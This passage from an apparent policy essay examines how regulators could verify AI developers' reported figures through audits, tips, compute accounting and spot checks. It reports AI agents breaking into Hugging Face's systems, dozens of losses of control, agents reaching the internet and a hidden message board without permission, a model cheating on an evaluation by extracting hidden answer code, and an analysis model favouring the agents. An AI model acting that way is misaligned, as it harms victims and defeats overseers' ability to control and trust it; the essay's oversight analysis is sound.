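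Both exceptions give the developer a lot of discretion. It makes the first judgement about whether a new model is similarly safe, and it could discourage suitable evaluators from applying by offering a low fee or unattractive terms. The AI Office can challenge these decisions. But Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and companies that don't sign can choose other ways to comply with the AI Act.

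The code also asks signatories to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models after release, including versions with fewer safeguards. Their tests could expose a false claim about what a model can do, but not a wrong compute figure or a false claim to have followed a safety framework, because the evaluators don't see the company's internal records.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. The platforms choose the auditors, though, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

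### Objections to audits

Audits would cost the largest developers little relative to their revenue. A permanent team of 20 people at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which Anthropic took in roughly every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. For a developer with revenue just above California's $500 million threshold, the same team would cost 2% of revenue. A law could scale the audit to the size of the company or, like Gujarat's experiment, require rechecks of only a random fifth of the figures.

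Lack of people is a bigger obstacle to audits than lack of money. The European AI Office is short of evaluators, and METR has only six people inside Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

AI can do some of the reading, but its analysis can be biased. METR's team relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although the same model accounted for about 5% of the activity they were investigating. They noticed that its analysis tended to favour the agents. The team used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI paid for, and still had to check the model's work themselves.

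Figures such as training compute take less specialised skill to check. A forensic accountant with some technical help could probably compare a developer's reported total with its logs and cloud bills, leaving the scarce experts free to examine the tests.

Companies also worry, reasonably, that auditors will leak their secrets. Details of how a developer trains its models could save a rival months of work, and Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it can't publish. But financial auditors already handle secrets that could move share prices, under contracts and professional rules that punish leaks. OpenAI's assessors work on site and on the company's devices, which reduces the risk further.

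The need for secrecy is a better reason to limit what an auditor publishes than what an auditor sees. A developer could send the unredacted findings to the regulator that received its original report. Under the present agreements, the developer can withhold the evidence from both regulators and the public, even when the auditor considers that evidence important.

The hardest objection to answer is that auditors come to depend on the companies they audit. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough to check Anthropic, has too few staff, and could lose any authority it has if Anthropic chose to take it away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard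 of independence for accountants.

METR has some protection against this. It took no payment for the OpenAI investigation, it discloses its ties, and it was frank about the redactions in its report on Anthropic. Goodfire's position looks weaker. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's assessments, so Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. The assessments may well make OpenAI's models safer, but they aren't much of a check on what OpenAI tells others.

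An evaluator that refuses payment from a developer still depends on that developer for access. The developer may deny access after a harsh report, and the evaluator's staff will know this even if nobody mentions it. Gujarat dealt with this problem by assigning auditors to factories, so that a factory couldn't replace a strict auditor. A regulator could also assign auditors to AI developers and pay the auditors from a levy on the industry.

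But a lottery needs enough qualified auditors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of groups can currently assess a frontier model, and many of their staff know each other. Until more groups can do this work, governments could employ some of the auditors directly. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compared embedded evaluators, answer to the government and have legal powers to see a bank's records, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

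## Which AI figures could be trusted without an audit?

Revenue is the only one of five important figures that regulators could trust with little more than a penalty for misreporting it, largely because accountants already check it for other reasons. For training compute and dangerous-capability scores, someone has to look at records the developer holds. A count of safety incidents can be wrong without anyone at the company knowing, so neither a fine nor a whistleblower can reliably correct it. Employees are most useful for disputing a developer's claim that it followed its own safety framework.

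### Revenue above $500 million

SB 53 applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Dozens of people in a finance department would know that figure, and it also appears in tax returns, bank records and the accounts shown to investors. A company that hid its size from California would probably have to deceive tax authorities or investors too, and the penalties for tax or securities fraud are much heavier than those under SB 53.

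For the largest developers there is nothing to argue about. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $500 million in less than three days.

The California Legislature did not define "gross revenues", which gives developers near the threshold a little discretion over what to count. Suppose a developer sells $600 million of access to its models through a cloud company's store, which keeps 20%. Its revenue is $600 million if it counts what customers paid, but $480 million if it counts what it received. Accounting rules determine which figure goes in the company's accounts, so the state could remove the ambiguity by adopting the figure in the audited accounts.

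### Training compute

Several teams each know part of the total, and perhaps only the person who fills in the form adds it up. The underlying records are good, because scheduling software logs every job and a developer that rents chips gets a bill.

Outsiders can estimate compute from the number of chips. Suppose a cloud company knows that a developer rented 50,000 chips for 90 days, and that each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed. Chips in a large training run usually manage 30% to 50% of that, so the total is between 1.2×10²⁶ and 1.9×10²⁶ operations. That whole range is above California's threshold. But if the developer says it used only 60% of the chips' time on this model, the range falls to between 0.7×10²⁶ and 1.2×10²⁶, and the cloud company can no longer tell whether the model is over the threshold.

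Electricity use has the same weakness. Those chips, with their servers and cooling, would draw roughly 70 megawatts, but a power meter can't show whether they were training a model or answering customers' questions.

More ambitious methods come from research on how rival governments could check each other's AI development. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe one in which inspectors re-run samples of a developer's declared training to confirm that it happened as described. They then check whether the declared jobs add up to the total implied by readings from power sensors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running part of the training and comparing the resulting weights with those of the model in use.

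Inspectors could also show that a training run did not happen, using what *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls "compute accounting". Suppose a developer's chips could have performed at most 5×10²⁶ operations in a year, and verified records account for 4.2×10²⁶. The remaining 0.8×10²⁶ is too little for a secret run above California's threshold of 10²⁶. But some of it could have been used to further train a model that the developer declared at 9×10²⁵, which would reach the threshold with another 1×10²⁵.

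Many of these technologies did not exist or had not been seriously tested when Baker and colleagues wrote their paper. The paper also considers governments determined to hide what they were doing. A regulator could do without most of these technologies if it had the power to demand cloud bills and job logs, and if the law specified what counts as training.

### A dangerous-capability score

Very few people may know the true result of a dangerous-capability test, as with the five who saw Dana's 31%, but the testing software normally saves every question, answer and grade. Once the model is on sale, outsiders can also run a similar test and check whether their score is close to the published one.

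Even when a test is repeated honestly, the results can differ widely. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model fails half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
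| As failure (its standard method) | About 11 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. A developer that wanted its model to look safer could publish the lowest one and truthfully say it had followed METR's standard method.

METR also warned readers not to treat this evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, but METR did not change any conclusions after OpenAI's review.

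Outsiders can usually repeat a test only on a finished model. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Some researchers want to use hardware to make test results checkable. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside a protected part of a chip that can certify which program it ran. An auditor could then test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes data-centre records that could show which tests a developer ran, at what point in training, and with what results. An auditor could use these records to find out, for example, that a developer ran five pathogen tests but published only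 four.

Neither proposal would show whether the test was good, or whether the model behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested. Repeat tests and a penalty for lying could catch or deter a large misstatement about a released model, but for an internal model someone independent has to read the test records.

### The number of safety incidents

OpenAI's agents spent 11 to 13 July 2026 inside Hugging Face's systems, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have known this on 15 July. If California had asked OpenAI that day how many other companies its models had broken into that month, OpenAI would presumably have answered "none". Even a billion-dollar fine for a false statement wouldn't have made that answer accurate.

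Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report gives its own security team a larger role:

- On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", whose owner it did not yet know.
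- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data.
- On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its internal systems.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and had come across the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

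On either account, OpenAI relied on the victim's evidence to connect its agents to the break-in.

Some employees had noticed parts of the problem much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking evaluation, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. An employee could have reported any of these warnings, but the break-in had not happened yet.

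Deterrence can only change what people choose to do. A large fine gives a company a reason to search its logs but doesn't help it know where to look. SB 53 may discourage searching, because the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it. A company that reads millions of transcripts will tend to report more incidents than one that reads none, even if its models are safer.

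The count also depends heavily on how an incident is defined. Under SB 53, OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control would include only those that killed or injured someone, if any did. The law also defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. If someone steals a model's weights and the theft leads only to property damage, the theft is an incident under the whistleblower chapter but not under the reporting chapter.

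Victims' reports are the best outside check. SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, though the office doesn't have to review these reports. Victims may not know whose model harmed them, as happened with Hugging Face, so the office would be more useful if it also received developers' security alerts and looked for details that match victims' reports, such as the same stolen credentials. When an agent damages only its developer's own systems, there is no outside victim to report it, so an auditor would have to find the incident in the logs.

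### "We followed our framework"

Each team at a developer knows whether it carried out its part of the safety framework, but perhaps nobody knows whether every team did. The evidence is in meeting minutes, sign-offs and the settings of monitoring software. Outsiders can compare published documents, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex, but they can't see whether a safeguard was switched on.

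Whistleblowers are more useful for this figure than for the other four. An engineer who knows that the approval step was off in March can disprove the claim with that fact alone. Confirming the claim takes far more work, because someone has to check every step.

The main obstacle is vague wording, since SB 53 lists ten subjects a framework must cover but not what developers must promise on each. Regulators could partly solve this by asking for specific statements, such as "monitoring covered all internal use from 1 March to 31 May, except for two outages". If such a statement were false, staff could recognise that more easily and a prosecutor could more easily prove it.

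| Figure | Who inside knows | Main records | Outside cross-check | Room in the definition | What would probably work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Finance staff | Accounts, tax returns | Tax authorities, investors | Little | Penalties, plus existing financial audits |
| Training compute | Several teams, each knowing part | Job logs, cloud bills | Chip rentals, power use | Large, unless the law says what counts | A clear definition and spot checks |
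| Dangerous-capability score | A small test team | Test transcripts and grades | Repeat tests after release | Large | Repeat tests, or an audit for internal models |
| Number of incidents | Possibly nobody | Agent transcripts, security alerts | Victims' reports | Very large | Audits of logs, plus victims' reports |
| Framework followed | Each team, for its own part | Sign-offs, minutes, settings | Comparing public documents | Very large | Whistleblowers, plus an audit to confirm |

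### How much tips and audits achieve together

A company that would gain $100 million from a lie and pay a $150 million fine if caught needs to face at least a 67% chance of detection before lying stops being profitable. Tips and audits can both contribute to that. If a tip exposes the lie with probability w, an audit exposes it with probability a, and the two are independent, the lie survives only when both fail. The chance of detection is therefore

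p = 1 − (1 − w)(1 − a)

With w = 0.2 and a = 0.5, p is 0.60 and the expected fine is $90 million, so lying is still profitable. If a better audit raises a to 0.6, p rises to 0.68 and the expected fine to $102 million, which is just enough to make lying unprofitable.

In this example, the audit has to catch most lies even if employees might report them. Without tips, it would have to catch 67%, and a 20% chance of a tip lowers that only to 58%. If employees expose just 4% of lies, as the research on corporate fraud suggests, the audit still has to catch 65%.

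Tips and audits may miss the same lies. Suppose half of all lies involve many people and leave good records, so that w = 0.4 and a = 0.9. The other half involve two or three loyal executives and leave few records, so that w = 0 and a = 0.3. On average, w is still 0.2 and a is still 0.6, but the chance of detection is 94% for the first group and 30% for the second. The average is 62%, which is too low to deter the lie. A careful liar would also choose the second kind.

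Baker and colleagues describe their six methods of checking as "largely independent", and two of them are whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. They say that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of the people involved, and interviews on how well those people can lie. Loyal employees could therefore defeat both. A company that punishes whistleblowers may also make its staff more guarded with auditors.

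Tips and audits can also make each other more effective. An auditor can use a tip to choose which of a thousand test runs to open, and an auditor's interview gives a nervous employee an easier way to mention a problem. Together they would then catch more lies than the formula predicts.

### Measures short of a full audit

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates self-reported test results as easy to introduce but giving "very little confidence" on their own. Regulators could ask for more than self-reported results without paying for a full audit of every report.

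One option is to make a named executive certify each report, as the heads of listed companies already do for their financial reports. This would discourage executives from staying deliberately ignorant, because they would want written assurance from the people below them. If 20 managers each spent two days a quarter checking their part of the report, at $2,000 per person per day, the checks would cost $320,000 a year.

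The main objection to certification is that executives can blame their subordinates. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for certifying false accounts under the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five former HealthSouth finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to the fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005 after his lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden it from him. Certification also can't correct an error that no manager knows about.

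A law could also make developers keep the records behind each figure, whereas SB 53's record-keeping rule covers only the redacted parts of published documents. Keeping all 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would cost only about $115,000 a year, assuming one megabyte per transcript and a storage price of $20 per terabyte per month.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed digital records of the data, code, computing environment and logs used in training. Each record would carry a digital fingerprint of the finished model, so a developer couldn't later present one model's records as another's. A signature shows that nobody has changed a record since it was signed, but the record could have been false from the start. Stored logs are also attractive to thieves and may contain users' private information. A company that fears investigators might record less.

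A regulator could use those records for random spot checks, for example by picking 10 of the 50 figures in a system card and demanding the evidence for each. If only one figure is false, the chance of picking it is 20%, so deterring a lie worth $100 million to the developer would take a $500 million fine, even if inspectors caught every false figure they checked. If five figures are false, the chance of picking at least one is 69%. Five inspectors working for two weeks would cost about $100,000.

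Spot checks work better for numbers than for judgements, and their results go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend combining periodic in-depth reviews with automated monitoring, and withdrawing a finding when its assumptions no longer hold.

A regulator could save money by auditing only after a tip, but it would catch no more lies than its informants suspected. If informants raise doubts about 40% of lies and audits confirm 90% of those, the regulator catches 36%. An audit that follows a tip may also expose the informant, as it could in Dana's case.

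Random audits would help with both problems. If the regulator also audited a quarter of the reports that nobody had complained about, it would catch about 50% of lies, and managers couldn't assume that an inspection meant someone had talked. Brundage and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which a new release or a serious incident triggers a review. These reviews don't depend on an insider speaking up, but the company still has to notice the incident.

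Finally, the law could punish companies for misleading an auditor. An SEC rule already forbids executives of listed companies from misleading the accountants who audit their finances. It now applies to Anthropic's accounts, but not to what the company tells METR about its models. A similar rule for safety auditors would cost honest companies little beyond legal advice. But it might make employees reluctant to talk without a lawyer present, and outsiders often learn what to ask from informal conversations. The law could reduce this problem by punishing only deliberate deception.

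Auditors would also need a legal right to demand answers, or a company could avoid the penalty by refusing to answer. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge doesn't give an auditor that right. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors overseen by a body like the one for US accounting firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for careless work, which would give auditors a reason to ask for the original logs instead of accepting a summary.
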